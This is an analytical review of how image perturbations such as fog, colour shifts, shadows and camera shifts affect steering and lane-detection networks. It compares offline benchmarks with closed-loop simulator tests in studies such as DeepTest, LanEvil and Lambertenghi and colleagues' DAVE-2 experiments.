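Testing a steering network on altered road photographs requires some way to judge whether its steering angle for each one is right. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) avoided labelling each new image by using a metamorphic test, a software engineering method that checks whether the outputs for two related inputs compare as they should. Its rule was that a small change to the image should leave the steering angle nearly unchanged. If a network goes straight on the original image but turns left when light rain is added, it has made an error, even if nobody can say exactly what the ideal angle is.

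A network passes the test on an altered image if

(θ_human − θ_altered)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ_human is the steering angle a human driver chose for the original image, θ_altered is the network's angle for the altered image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on original images, and λ sets the tolerance. The formula compares the network's angle with the driver's, not with the network's own angle for the original image, so a network that was already far off on the original can also fail.

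Tian and colleagues mainly report results for λ = 5, which is a generous tolerance. They scaled the steering angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees at the front wheels, and they give mean squared errors between 0.05 and 0.10. A prediction therefore counts as an error only when it is off by at least 13 to 18 degrees, depending on the network, with the widest margin for the least accurate one.

The three networks, Chauffeur, Epoch and Rambo, all placed in the top six of a competition run by the online school Udacity. The table shows how many errors each made. The "guided combinations" come from a search for sets of changes that activate parts of the network that earlier test images had left inactive.

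| Change to the image | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Guided combinations | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 | 144 |
| Translation | 21 | 35 | 0 | 56 |
| Contrast | 31 | 12 | 0 | 43 |
| Blur | 3 | 27 | 11 | 41 |
| Shear | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| Rotation | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Scaling | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

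Fog accounts for 70% of the 6,339 errors, but Rambo made nearly all of the fog errors. Chauffeur made three times as many errors in rain as in fog. Rambo may have done poorly in fog because it takes the differences between three consecutive frames as input, and a haze that halves the contrast of each frame also halves those differences.

The totals can't be used to rank the changes by harm, because Tian and colleagues filtered the seven simple changes and not the others. They kept a simple change at a given strength only if it raised or lowered the network's mean squared error by no more than 0.03. A rotation that badly disrupted the steering on most images was therefore not counted. In a separate retraining experiment, fog raised Epoch's error from 0.10 to 0.18, so it would have failed the same filter. The totals also depend on the tolerance, λ. At λ = 1, the simple changes produce far more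 errors than fog.

The retraining experiment also shows how much of the harm came from the network's unfamiliarity with fog and rain. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with two thirds of the foggy and rainy images added to its training data and tested it on the rest. Epoch's error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and it improved slightly on the original images. The foggy and rainy images used for training and testing came from the same Photoshop-style filters, so the result is weak evidence about real fog.

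### When a shifted image needs a different angle

Fog doesn't change where the road goes, so the driver's original steering angle remains a fair standard. This is less clear when the image is shifted or rotated. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, shifting the whole image 25 pixels to the right has roughly the same effect as turning the camera 1.4 degrees to the left. If the camera has slipped in its mount, the car is still pointing straight ahead and the correct steering angle is unchanged. But if the car itself has turned 1.4 degrees to the left, the image is almost the same and the driver should steer right.

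A network that steers right is therefore wrong in the first situation and correct in the second, and a single image isn't enough to tell which one applies. Scoring against the original angle means assuming that the camera slipped. That assumption suits a study of misaligned cameras, but a poor score isn't evidence that the network misinterprets roads.

Tian and colleagues acknowledge the problem for large rotations, where the correct steering angle depends on what the picture shows, and they use the filter for this reason. They also checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms, including 27 of the 330 from simple changes. One of their examples is an image shifted by 50 pixels in each direction. They say that such judgements are subjective.

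Hitting a pothole also briefly changes the camera's angle. *Towards Increasing the Robustness of Predictive Steering-Control Autonomous Navigation Systems* (2023) simulates this effect for a Toyota Corolla, treating the car as a rigid body without suspension. According to the paper, the simulated angles are probably too large because a real suspension would absorb part of the jolt.

### Sensitivity to blur, noise and colour

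Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, tried to put different perturbations on a common scale. They applied nine to recorded drives: Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise, radial distortion (which bends straight lines, as a wide-angle lens does), and changes to six colour channels. The channels were red, green, blue, hue, saturation and value, which is roughly a pixel's brightness.

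They scored steering by *mean accuracy*. For each of six thresholds, from 1.5 to 75 degrees, they calculated the share of images on which the network's error was below the threshold, then averaged the six shares. An error of 5 degrees is below four of the six thresholds, so that image scores 67%. The angles are probably those of the steering wheel, since a car's front wheels can't turn 75 degrees.

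To measure how much a perturbation changed the images, Shen and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. This passes two sets of images through a network trained to classify photographs and compares the statistics of the features it extracts. Their measure of harm is the slope

sensitivity = change in mean accuracy / change in FID

By this measure, steering was most sensitive to changes in value and least sensitive to blur and noise. As a group, changes to the colour channels did more harm than blur, noise and distortion. Darkening and lightening the same channel had different effects even at equal FID.

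This is almost the reverse of the order found for segmentation, where noise was often the worst corruption and brightness one of the milder ones. Part of the contrast comes from what each team meant by a brightness change. Shen and colleagues blended every pixel with a fixed limit:

v′ = α · limit + (1 − α) · v

The limit for value is 255 in the lighter direction and 10 in the darker one. At α = 0.8 in the lighter direction, a lane marking with a value of 200 becomes 244 and asphalt with a value of 50 becomes 214, so the difference between them falls from 150 to 30. This perturbation resembles an even haze that makes lane markings hard to see, whereas plain brightening preserves contrast.

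Dividing by FID also makes perturbations that raise FID sharply look less harmful. Suppose noise lowers a network's accuracy by 20 points and raises FID by 200, while a brightness change lowers accuracy by 10 points and raises FID by 25. Noise does twice the damage, but the network's sensitivity to it is only 0.1 points per unit of FID, compared with 0.4 for brightness. The classifier features used to compute FID react strongly to noise, so the low sensitivity may partly reflect noise's high FID. The result supports the claim that steering networks are vulnerable to lost contrast and shifted colours, but it doesn't establish that noise is harmless.

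*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) generates foggy images designed to mislead steering networks, and these images change the predicted steering angles considerably. The results show a worst case and don't estimate how much ordinary fog affects steering.

### What training recovers

Shen and colleagues used their scale to train a more robust network. In each round, they tested the network on several strengths of every perturbation and picked the most harmful strength of each. They then trained it on the nine resulting sets of images together with the clean ones. Finally, they trained it briefly on clean images alone, stopping if overall accuracy on clean and perturbed images began to fall.

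They report gains over an ordinary network, but the absolute scores are easier to interpret. *AutoJoin* (Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues, 2022) gives absolute scores from its own comparison and introduces a method, also called AutoJoin, that trains the network to reconstruct the clean image from the perturbed one while it learns to steer. The table shows mean accuracy, in percent, on SullyChen, a collection of road footage with recorded steering angles. "New types" are corruptions absent from training, such as snow, fog, frost and motion blur.

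| Training method | Clean | One perturbation | Several combined | New types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 86.2 | 66.2 | 38.5 | 67.4 |
| Shen and colleagues | 87.4 | 84.7 | 53.7 | 78.5 |
| AutoJoin | 89.5 | 86.9 | 64.7 | 81.9 |

Shen and colleagues' method recovered 93% of the accuracy lost to single perturbations, 59% of the loss to new types and 32% of the loss to combinations. The 32% figure is uncertain because their own paper gives a much higher accuracy for combinations, 74.6%. Either way, combinations remain the hardest case, and they are common on the road. A wet evening, for example, combines darkness, glare and blur.

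The average steering error shows the scale better. For the network trained on clean images, Villarreal and colleagues found that it rose from 3.4 on clean images to 11.3 under single perturbations and 25.0 under combinations. The effect also varied with the dataset. On footage from the robotaxi company Waymo, single perturbations lowered mean accuracy by only 6 points, but accuracy on the clean images was just 62%, so it had less room to fall.

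One of their experiments tests the importance of brightness and colour without using FID for scoring. They trained AutoJoin several times, leaving out some of the perturbations each time. Without changes to hue, saturation and value, accuracy on images with combined perturbations fell from 64.7% to 50.2%, the lowest result of all. Without blur, noise and distortion, it fell only to 59.5%. This agrees with the sensitivity result but doesn't fully confirm it, because most of the perturbations in the combined test images affect colour.

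Most of this evidence comes from one small network, DAVE-2, which Nvidia designed in 2016 and Lambertenghi and colleagues later tested in closed loop.

### Shadows, cracks and reflections on the road

Filters such as blur and noise treat the whole picture alike. Roads also present a local problem, because many things on them look like lane lines. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LanEvil*, built the first large test of this kind. They call the disturbances "environmental illusions" and define 14 types in four categories:

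- road damage: cracks, repaired strips, tyre marks and guard rails
- traffic obstruction: pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles that hide the markings
- shadow: from streetlights, fences, railings and overhead wires
- reflection: of sunlight, streetlights and other vehicles

Zhang and colleagues changed the scene in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, instead of editing finished images. They painted cracks on the road, added traffic, or moved the sun until a fence cast its shadow across the lane. Then they drove a virtual car through the scene and recorded the images from its camera. A shadow made this way follows the road surface and stays in place as the car approaches. The 94 scenes produced 50,292 test images, including about 14,000 unaltered versions for comparison. The alterations have five severity levels.

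The team trained five lane detectors, one of each main design, on 40,000 clean images from the simulator. SCNN labels pixels, GANet finds key points and joins them into lines, and LaneATT adjusts preset candidate lines. UFLD picks the most likely position in each image row, and BezierLaneNet fits a curve. On average, the illusions reduced lane accuracy by 5.37 percentage points and F1 by 10.70. Shadows lowered accuracy most, by 7.39 points.

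*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026), an extended benchmark, reports slightly smaller average losses of 5.27 points in accuracy and 10.49 in F1. Shadows reduce accuracy by 7.20 points on average. The whole difference comes from two added detectors, LaneFormer and CLRNet, as the results for the original five are identical in both papers. The table shows the 2026 losses in percentage points.

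| Detector | Road damage, accuracy | Traffic obstruction, accuracy | Shadow, accuracy | Reflection, accuracy | All, accuracy | All, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 2.43 | 2.66 | 6.59 | 7.59 | 5.32 | 10.85 |
| UFLD | 2.57 | 1.94 | 6.27 | 6.42 | 4.44 | 8.08 |
| BezierLaneNet | 2.62 | 3.07 | 9.54 | 5.87 | 5.52 | 8.46 |
| GANet | 4.01 | 4.22 | 9.58 | 10.02 | 7.53 | 14.61 |
| SCNN | 0.84 | 2.50 | 4.95 | 4.16 | 4.05 | 11.49 |
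| LaneFormer | 2.92 | 3.53 | 7.21 | 7.52 | 5.29 | 10.43 |
| CLRNet | 2.75 | 2.81 | 6.27 | 7.05 | 4.72 | 9.51 |
| Mean | 2.59 | 2.96 | 7.20 | 6.95 | 5.27 | 10.49 |

Both papers identify shadows as the most harmful category, but their lead over reflections is small. Reflections reduced accuracy more than shadows did for five of the seven detectors. Shadows rank first on average mainly because BezierLaneNet performed so badly on them. Reflections did more harm to F1, lowering it by an average of 13.4 points, against 12.8 for shadows. The safer conclusion is that shadows and reflections each reduce accuracy more than twice as much as damaged roads or traffic. The main results average over the types within each category, so they don't show whether a railing's shadow is worse than a wire's.

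Losses also rise steeply with severity, which the averages don't show. In the 2026 results, accuracy fell by 2.5 points at level 1 and 19.1 points at level 5, and F1 fell by 6.9 and 33.9 points. The reported average accuracy loss of 5.27 points must come mostly from mild images, because counting all five levels equally would give a loss of at least 5.8 points, even if levels 2 to 4 were no worse than level 1.

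Losses were larger on real photographs. In the 2024 study, the team drove a car with a camera along motorways and city streets and selected 1,400 frames that show the 14 types of disturbance, plus ordinary frames for comparison. A LaneATT model trained on real motorway images lost 13.6 points of accuracy in shadow, 12.8 in reflections, 8.6 behind traffic and 7.5 on damaged roads. Lighting effects again reduced accuracy more than the other two categories, though the disturbed and ordinary frames don't show the same moment, so other differences between them may contribute to the losses.

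The perturbations rank differently by harm for models that answer questions about a driving scene in words. The 2026 benchmark includes four such models and uses ChatGPT to grade how well their answers match the expected ones. Traffic obstruction lowered their scores most, by 3.3 points on average, and shadow least, by 0.6. Describing a scene correctly requires less precision than placing a line to within 20 pixels, so a displaced lane line may not change the answer.

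### OpenPilot and Apollo in simulation

To test whether lane detection errors would change a car's path, Zhang and colleagues connected their 2024 scenes to OpenPilot, open-source driver assistance software used in production cars, and let it drive in the CARLA simulator at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). They chose eight scenes, two from each category, and repeated each run five times. They counted a disturbance as successful if the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds.

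Road damage met this criterion in 92.31% of frames. In the scene with tyre marks, OpenPilot misread the lane in nearly every frame and the car hit a wall. Yet road damage was the mildest category in the offline test. The average loss can be small even if the detector follows the wrong line in a few images, and in a closed loop those few errors can cause a crash.

A deviation of 0.285 metres, however, is only a third of the 0.85 metres that an ordinary car has to spare on each side. The paper also gives no comparable rate for OpenPilot on the undisturbed road, so it is unclear how much the car would have wandered anyway.

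The team measured failure differently for Apollo, Baidu's driving platform. Apollo stops when it encounters lane lines in its way, so the team counted stops, which occurred in six of eight scenes. An unnecessary stop is dangerous in moving traffic, but it is a different failure from steering into a wall, so the two results can't be combined into one rate. The 2026 paper leaves Apollo out.

Zhang and colleagues also made a comparison that the OpenPilot test lacks. They ran LMDrive, a driving model that combines camera images with language instructions, through eight scenes with and without illusions. The car exceeded the 0.285-metre limit in 77.5% of cases with illusions and 11.25% without. They also built four tabletop routes for small robots, using adjustable lamps to cast shadows and textured patches to imitate road damage. A robot steering by LaneATT completed 32 of 40 runs on the plain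 routes and 9 of 40 on the altered ones. The robot moved at 0.2 metres per second and chose twice a second whether to go left, right or straight, so the size of the drop can't be extrapolated to a car.

### Patterns that look like lane lines

Shadows can create false lane lines, whereas fog and blur obscure the real ones. A lane detector identifies lanes by long, thin, high-contrast stripes that run along the road and converge in the distance. Sunlight passing through a railing or between the shadows of two wires can form bright stripes of the same shape and colour on the asphalt. If the detector can't find a line, it may report low confidence, and the software can then continue along the last known path or alert the driver. But the detector can assign high confidence to a false line, in which case the driver gets no warning.

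A false line, such as the shadow of a fence, also persists from frame to frame because it stays fixed to the road and moves through the image as paint would. Smoothing over time can filter out pixel noise but not this kind of line, and it may even strengthen the mistake.

In LanEvil, the illusions reduced F1 by about twice as many points as accuracy, which is consistent with detectors reporting false lines. Accuracy depends only on points along the true lines, so a detector that finds both lines of a lane and adds a false third can still score 100%, while its precision falls to 2/3 and its F1 to 0.8. But missed lines also lower F1, so the gap doesn't prove that false lines were the main problem.

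In the 2024 study, retraining the detectors on images with small, deliberately harmful pixel changes made them 1.45 points less accurate on the illusions. The study's own method, which cut out regions that had drawn a detector's attention away from the real lines and blended them into other training images, raised accuracy by 3.76 points. Detectors apparently need training on misleading patches, and training them to resist fine-grained noise is not a substitute.

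Resemblance to lane lines can't fully explain the harm. Tyre marks and repaired strips look like lane lines, yet their category did the least harm offline. Reflections did about as much harm as shadows, although glare on a wet road mostly hides markings rather than imitating them. The shadow scenes also change the light over a large area, so lost contrast may cause part of their effect.

A decisive experiment would test the same detectors on lane-like patterns and on fog, blur or noise of comparable severity. The closest result in the 2026 paper is that LaneATT, after retraining with an improved version of the team's method, stayed between 74% and 88% accurate under weather, blur, noise and other changes to the whole image. That suggests such changes are manageable for a lane detector, but their severity levels don't correspond to those of the illusions, and the retraining had already made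 the detector more robust.

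## Lane keeping in simulators with perturbed camera frames

Lambertenghi and colleagues ran an unusually broad closed-loop test of image perturbations. A network drove two simulated cars while software altered every camera frame. Shifting, rescaling or recolouring the image caused the most failures. In the same study, noise did the most damage to a segmentation network but seldom caused driving failures.

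### The choice of perturbations

The 38 types in the catalogue came from a literature search that returned 2,943 papers. The team worked down a ranked list of them until ten studies in a row added nothing new, and ended with 20 sources. It then dropped six types:

- Zoom blur took 95.6 milliseconds per frame, almost three times the 33 milliseconds available.
- Rotation, shear and reflection can distort a scene until even a person couldn't choose a sensible steering angle.
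- Two methods that repaint the image with a generative network either need input that resembles their own training images or produce unrealistic scenes.

The second exclusion affects the results because it leaves out small tilts, such as a camera knocked askew by two degrees, which are ordinary faults. It also leaves out upside-down images, but those are not a useful test of a driving system. The only geometric perturbations left are translation and scaling. The catalogue also lacks most camera failures, such as dead pixels and lost frames.

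To set the severity levels, the researchers strengthened each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, set the maximum just below that point, and divided the range into five equal steps.

A few of the remaining 32 types are unfamiliar outside image processing. The false colour perturbation swaps, inverts or averages the colour channels. Phase scrambling treats the image as a sum of wave patterns and shifts them relative to each other, which breaks up edges but keeps the overall mix of coarse and fine detail. Sample pairing blends one region of the image into another. Histogram equalisation spreads the brightness values over the full range, which raises contrast.

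### The test drives

DAVE-2, the small network used for most of the offline steering results, drove the simulated car. This version controls the throttle as well as the steering, so it provides both lane keeping and simple cruise control. It learned by imitating a human who drove in the right-hand lane.

The team trained one copy of the model in each of two open-source simulators. One is from Udacity, the online school behind the steering competition, and the other simulates the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car. On clean images, each copy completed all ten test roads, which ranged from straight to very curvy.

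The study tested each perturbation on ten roads at five severity levels, so each success rate is based on 50 drives. The difference between 94% and 96% is a single drive, which is not meaningful. The study tested increased and decreased saturation separately, which makes 33 perturbations and 1,650 perturbed drives per simulator. Of these drives, 26% failed in Udacity and 15% failed in Donkey Car.

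For comparison, the team tested SegFormer, a transformer-based segmentation network, offline on images with the same perturbations. The images came from Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-rendered street scenes modelled on real ones. The team left out the geometric perturbations because they are harder to score.

The table shows the most harmful perturbations for each system, and some milder ones for contrast.

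| Perturbation | Udacity, success | Donkey Car, success | SegFormer, average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.66 |
| Translation | 20% | 64% | not tested |
| False colour | 24% | 82% | 0.50 |
| Snow | 30% | 96% | 0.64 |
| Histogram equalisation | 52% | 74% | 0.65 |
| Fog | 54% | 90% | 0.56 |
| Sample pairing | 54% | 90% | 0.41 |
| Phase scrambling | 56% | 46% | 0.50 |
| Black patches | 58% | 66% | 0.65 |
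| Increased saturation | 68% | 46% | 0.65 |
| Scaling | 70% | 46% | not tested |
| Motion blur | 84% | 94% | 0.63 |
| Gaussian noise | 86% | 98% | 0.43 |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% | 0.66 |
| Brightness | 92% | 96% | 0.66 |
| Impulse noise | 96% | 100% | 0.41 |

As with the older segmentation networks, impulse noise was among the most harmful corruptions for SegFormer, and brightness did no harm. But snow, which was among the most harmful for several of those networks, lowered SegFormer's score by only 3%. The same snow filter stopped the Udacity car in 35 of 50 drives.

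### Averages by perturbation family

Lambertenghi and colleagues don't report averages by family, so the figures below were calculated for this report from their results for individual perturbations, each weighted equally. The "left the road" columns count only drives in which the car left its lane, and the last column gives the loss relative to SegFormer's clean score.

| Family | Perturbations | Udacity, all failures | Udacity, left the road | Donkey Car, all failures | Donkey Car, left the road | SegFormer, IoU loss |
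|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 2 | 55% | 34% | 45% | 33% | not tested |
| Colour and tone | 8 | 38% | 26.5% | 25% | 15.5% | 7% |
| Weather | 5 | 33% | 32% | 14% | 12% | 5% |
| Distortion | 4 | 23% | 21.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 12% |
| Graphic pattern | 5 | 16% | 13% | 18% | 14% | 2% |
| Noise | 5 | 13% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 24% |
| Blur | 4 | 9.5% | 5% | 4% | 4% | 9% |

Geometric perturbations did the most harm on average in both simulators, followed by colour changes, while noise and blur did the least. The average for geometric perturbations covers only two of them, though both were harmful in both simulators. Harm varied widely within other families. In the weather family, for example, the Udacity car failed in 70% of drives with snow and 8% with changed brightness. A different selection of perturbations or severity levels could therefore change the averages considerably.

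For segmentation, the order is almost reversed. Noise does the most harm instead of ranking near the bottom, and graphic patterns do little. Across the 31 individual perturbations that all three systems faced, the correlation between SegFormer's loss and the failure rate is 0.09 in Udacity and −0.15 in Donkey Car, so the harm to the segmentation network would not have helped predict whether the steering network crashed.

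### Why noise spares the steering

DAVE-2 reduces the whole image to two numbers for steering, so errors in different parts of the image can cancel out, whereas SegFormer segments the image by labeling every pixel, and each wrong label lowers its score.

Errors can also cancel over time if the noise is new in every frame. If each frame adds an independent random error of 2 degrees to the steering angle, then at 20 frames per second the average error over one second is about 2 / √20 ≈ 0.45 degrees. The car responds too slowly to follow each jerk of the wheel, and if it drifts, the network can correct the drift using the next images.

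A shifted image produces an error in the same direction every time. Take a network that steers towards the middle of the lane 10 metres ahead, and a camera with a focal length of 280 pixels, which suits an image 320 pixels wide. If the image shifts sideways by Δ pixels, that target appears displaced by

offset = 10 · Δ / 280 metres

When the camera image is shifted sideways, the network steers until the target looks straight ahead again. On a straight road, this leaves the car off centre by the distance the target appeared to move. A shift of 20 pixels puts the car 0.7 metres to one side. An ordinary car with 0.85 metres to spare on each side stays in its lane, but a shift of 30 pixels takes it 1.1 metres off centre and over the line. Feedback doesn't correct the error, because the car appears to be in the right place in the shifted image.

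Testing in a simulator also removes a scoring problem in offline tests of shifted images, where the shift may change which steering angle is correct. The simulator software shifts the image, but the car's true position is known, so a car that leaves its lane has failed regardless of the steering angle the shifted image suggested.

The effect of colour changes needs a different explanation, because recolouring leaves every edge in place. Each copy of DAVE-2 was trained on only one simulator's scenery and may have learned to tell road from verge partly by colour. The greyscale results support this, since removing all colour made the Udacity car fail in 34% of drives and the Donkey Car in 12%, even though the lane markings stayed visible.

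Not all steering networks depend on colour in this way. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) converted real road photographs to a single colour channel and gave them to three networks from the Udacity competition. The steering angles changed by no more than 0.006 degrees on average. The test was offline, but a change this small would hardly matter in a closed loop either.

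The high rank of colour changes may therefore reflect DAVE-2 and its narrow training more than lane keeping in general. It agrees, however, with offline experiments by Shen and colleagues, who found the same kind of network more sensitive to colour channels than to blur or noise. Their severity measure made noise look mild, but this weakness doesn't affect the closed-loop result.

The comparison with SegFormer involves a different task, network, set of images and type of test. It shows that a ranking from segmentation can't be transferred to lane keeping, but not which of these differences matters most. Running DAVE-2 offline on the same perturbed frames would separate the effect of the closed loop from the effects of the other differences.

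### Leaving the road and running out of time

Of the 426 failures in Udacity, 315 were lane departures and 111 were timeouts after 200 seconds. Donkey Car had 177 departures and 67 timeouts.

Separating timeouts from lane departures changes how harmful some perturbations appear. Increased saturation ties for worst in Donkey Car, with 27 failures in 50 drives, but all 27 were timeouts and the car never left its lane. In Udacity, 16 of the 17 failures with JPEG compression and 18 of the 24 with histogram equalisation were also timeouts, while all the failures with snow and false colour were departures. If only departures count, weather perturbations are almost as harmful in Udacity as geometric ones.

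A driver can easily notice that the car is crawling and press the accelerator, although a sudden loss of speed on a motorway is dangerous. If the car drifts out of its lane, the driver may have only a second or two to react.

Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute most departures to steering errors and the timeouts to the cruise control. The driving times suggest that speed also contributed to the departures. The Udacity car took 97 seconds on average to finish a road on clean images, but its completed drives took 33 seconds in snow, 41 with false colour and 52 in fog. A car that enters a bend at two or three times its usual speed has much less room for a steering error.

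Part of this difference could be a selection effect, since the car may have completed mainly the straighter, faster roads. Selection can't explain the result for Poisson noise, a grain that grows with brightness, because the car completed all 50 drives under it, in 50 seconds on average. The noise nearly doubled the car's speed without causing any failures, so high speed alone wasn't enough to push it off the road.

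The drive times for geometric perturbations are hard to trust. Successful drives in Udacity reportedly averaged 221 seconds under scaling and 324 under translation, although a drive should have counted as a failure after 200 seconds. Either these times are wrong or the team didn't apply the limit uniformly, so it is uncertain how many drives under geometric perturbations, the most harmful family, were slow successes and how many were timeouts.

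Noise and blur also made the car weave a great deal in the Udacity simulator, even though it usually reached the end of the road. Jitter (the rate of change of the cross-track error, relative to the width of the lane) was 2.8% on clean images, 45% under Gaussian noise and 46% under motion blur. Such weaving would alarm a passenger, and it might cause an accident in a narrower lane or beside a lorry.

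### Why the simulators disagree

Results from the two simulators agree more on perturbation families than on individual perturbations. Across all 33 perturbations, the correlation between the two sets of failure rates is only 0.35. Snow is the most striking case, with 35 failures in Udacity and two in Donkey Car. Contrast caused more failures in Donkey Car (24) than in Udacity (five).

Lambertenghi and colleagues think the likely reason is how each simulator moves the car. Udacity calculates the friction between wheels and road, so a car that goes too fast can slide and takes time to respond. Donkey Car uses a kinematic model, which works out the next position directly from the commands and current movement, so the car can't skid and a brief steering or throttle error is easier to undo.

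This account fits the larger number of failures and greater jitter in Udacity, but it doesn't explain why contrast, scaling and increased saturation did more harm in Donkey Car. The reason may be that the two copies of DAVE-2 were trained on different scenery and are, as the team acknowledges, effectively two different models. Testing one network in both physics models, with the same graphics, would show whether the physics causes the differences.

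Neither simulator closely represents a production car. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) reports earlier tests in which the steering angles of three lane-keeping networks were statistically indistinguishable between the physical Donkey Car and its simulator. This is good evidence that the simulator matches a shoebox-sized car on an indoor track. A production car weighs more than a tonne, and its response to steering changes with speed, load and road grip.

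### Retraining and simulated weather

Lambertenghi and colleagues also asked whether training DAVE-2 on artificial perturbations would help it drive in weather rendered by the simulator. Udacity can render rain, snow and fog, and the team added four lighting conditions: dawn, moonshine, starry and dark/overcast.

For the retraining, DAVE-2 drove two new roads while the software perturbed its images. A second controller, which knew the exact course of the road and the car's position, recorded the commands it would have given but did not steer the car. DAVE-2 then trained on the images and recorded commands for one pass through the data. This gave it the correct responses to situations that a good driver would never get into, such as a car already drifting towards the verge.

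The paper describes 15 test roads, but its percentages and failure counts fit 14. In fog, for example, it reports a 14% success rate and 12 failures, which matches 2 successful drives out of 14 (14.3%). The table therefore gives successful drives out of 14.

| Condition | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 9 | 11 |
| Fog | 2 | 8 |
| Moonshine | 3 | 11 |
| Starry | 3 | 11 |
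| Snow | 5 | 11 |
| Rain | 6 | 11 |
| Dark/overcast | 7 | 12 |
| Dawn | 8 | 9 |

The paper's 5% success rate for dark/overcast conditions before retraining is probably a misprint for 50%. The paper lists only seven failures, which on 14 roads would make 50%, and no whole number of successes on 14 or 15 roads gives 5%. If so, the paper's largest improvement, from 5% to 85%, was actually from 50% to 85%, and the largest gains were in moonshine and starry conditions, from 21% to 78%. In fog, success rose from 14% to 57%.

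Across the seven weather and lighting conditions, the car completed 34 of 98 drives before retraining and 73 after. The retraining included none of these rendered conditions, so the network wasn't simply memorising them. SegFormer also improved in rendered fog and rain after similar retraining.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from the perturbations. The retrained network had also trained on two more roads and learned from a controller that could recover, and it improved in clear weather too. The study had no control network trained on the same roads with clean images. The retrained car also drove less smoothly, with jitter in clear weather rising from 2.3% to 5.2%.

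Even so, the result suggests that the harm a perturbation does depends partly on how the model was trained. Before retraining, fog was the worst rendered condition, and darkness was also a serious problem. After retraining, every condition except fog and dawn was at least as easy as clear weather.

### Moving overlays and targeted perturbations

Most of the filters in the 2025 study treat each frame separately. *PerturbationDrive*, the 2026 description of the team's software, adds moving perturbations. Besides the droplets and flakes on the lens, Leonhard and colleagues overlay green-screen video clips of rain, snow, smoke, birds or glare. The software makes the green parts transparent and synchronizes the clip with the camera, so a streak of rain moves naturally from one frame to the next. Severity is the opacity of the overlay, from 20% to 100%.

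How long a perturbation persists across frames could matter more to a steering network than how it looks, because errors caused by flickering snowflakes can average out, as those caused by noise do. The 2025 study's snow filter may therefore be too mild in this respect, even though it was harmful in the Udacity simulator.

The software can also perturb only the pixels that most influence the network's output. It selects them with a saliency map, which estimates each pixel's influence. It can instead alter the least influential pixels or, as a control, the same number of pixels chosen at random.

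That control lets researchers compare blurring a random tenth of the image with blurring the most influential tenth. If only the second sends the car off the road, the location of the damage matters more than its kind. However, targeted perturbations are closer to a worst case than to ordinary conditions, because dirt doesn't collect specifically over the lane markings.

Leonhard and colleagues tested 49 perturbations at five severity levels on ten roads, a total of 2,450 scenarios, again using DAVE-2 in the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators. Each road had eight segments of 25 metres, with angles of up to 35 degrees between them. They ranked the perturbations by how much each degraded the driving. They use this ranking inside the software but don't publish it, so readers can't yet check the 2025 results against it.

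The ranking is used in an automated search for failures, which varies the number of bends, their average sharpness, and the type and severity of the perturbation. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the combinations that produce the worst driving and varies them further. It needs the perturbation types ranked by harm so that a small change in type leads to a slightly more harmful perturbation instead of an arbitrary one.

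By default, a search can run 7,500 drives of 30 seconds each, or more than 62 hours of simulated driving. It finds dangerous combinations that a fixed set of tests would miss, such as a moderate blur that is dangerous only in a sharp left-hand bend. But the share of drives that fail isn't a failure rate, because the algorithm is designed to return to conditions in which the car does badly.

A simpler mode raises each perturbation from the lowest severity until the car fails, then moves on to the next. This gives the lowest severity at which each perturbation causes a failure, which is arguably more useful to an engineer than an average over five levels. The software now also works with CARLA, a more realistic simulator than the other two.

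### Do offline errors predict failures on the road?

Closed-loop tests are slow, so it would help if large offline errors reliably identified the drives that go wrong. Ul Haq and colleagues tested whether they do, using three networks from the Udacity competition: Autumn, Chauffeur (also tested in *DeepTest*) and Komanda. They used PreScan, a commercial simulator, to generate 90 scenarios with varied roads, traffic, weather and surroundings.

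The team tested each network twice on every scenario, once offline and once in closed loop. In the offline test, the simulator's autopilot drove, and the network failed if its steering angles differed from the correct ones by an average of 2.5 degrees or more. In the closed-loop test, the network drove, and it failed if it strayed about a metre or more from the centre of the lane. The table gives totals across the three networks.

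| Offline result | Car stayed close to the centre | Car strayed too far |
|---|---|---|
| Average error below 2.5 degrees | 44 | 150 |
| Average error 2.5 degrees or more | 2 | 74 |

A large offline error reliably predicted that the car would stray, which it did in 74 of 76 such cases. But the offline test missed 150 of the 224 closed-loop failures, about two thirds. In one scenario, the error stayed below 1 degree in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that small errors accumulate when the network drives.

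The researchers also looked for types of scenario, such as straight roads or rain, in which the less demanding test would be good enough. No rule predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy, and the rules differed between networks.

The number of missed failures depends partly on how the team matched the two thresholds. It calculated that a steering error of 2.5 degrees would take a car one metre off course in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, or over 22.5 metres. This is correct for a car travelling in a straight line 2.5 degrees off the direction of the road. But front wheels held 2.5 degrees off keep turning the car, and would carry an ordinary one about 4 metres sideways over that distance. An error of 0.6 degrees would be enough to move it one metre.

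If the angles refer to the front wheels, as the team assumes, the offline threshold was very lenient for steady errors. Ul Haq and colleagues report that other reasonable thresholds lead to the same conclusion. The networks were also at a disadvantage because they had been trained on real footage in sunny weather. They failed in 83% of the closed-loop drives.

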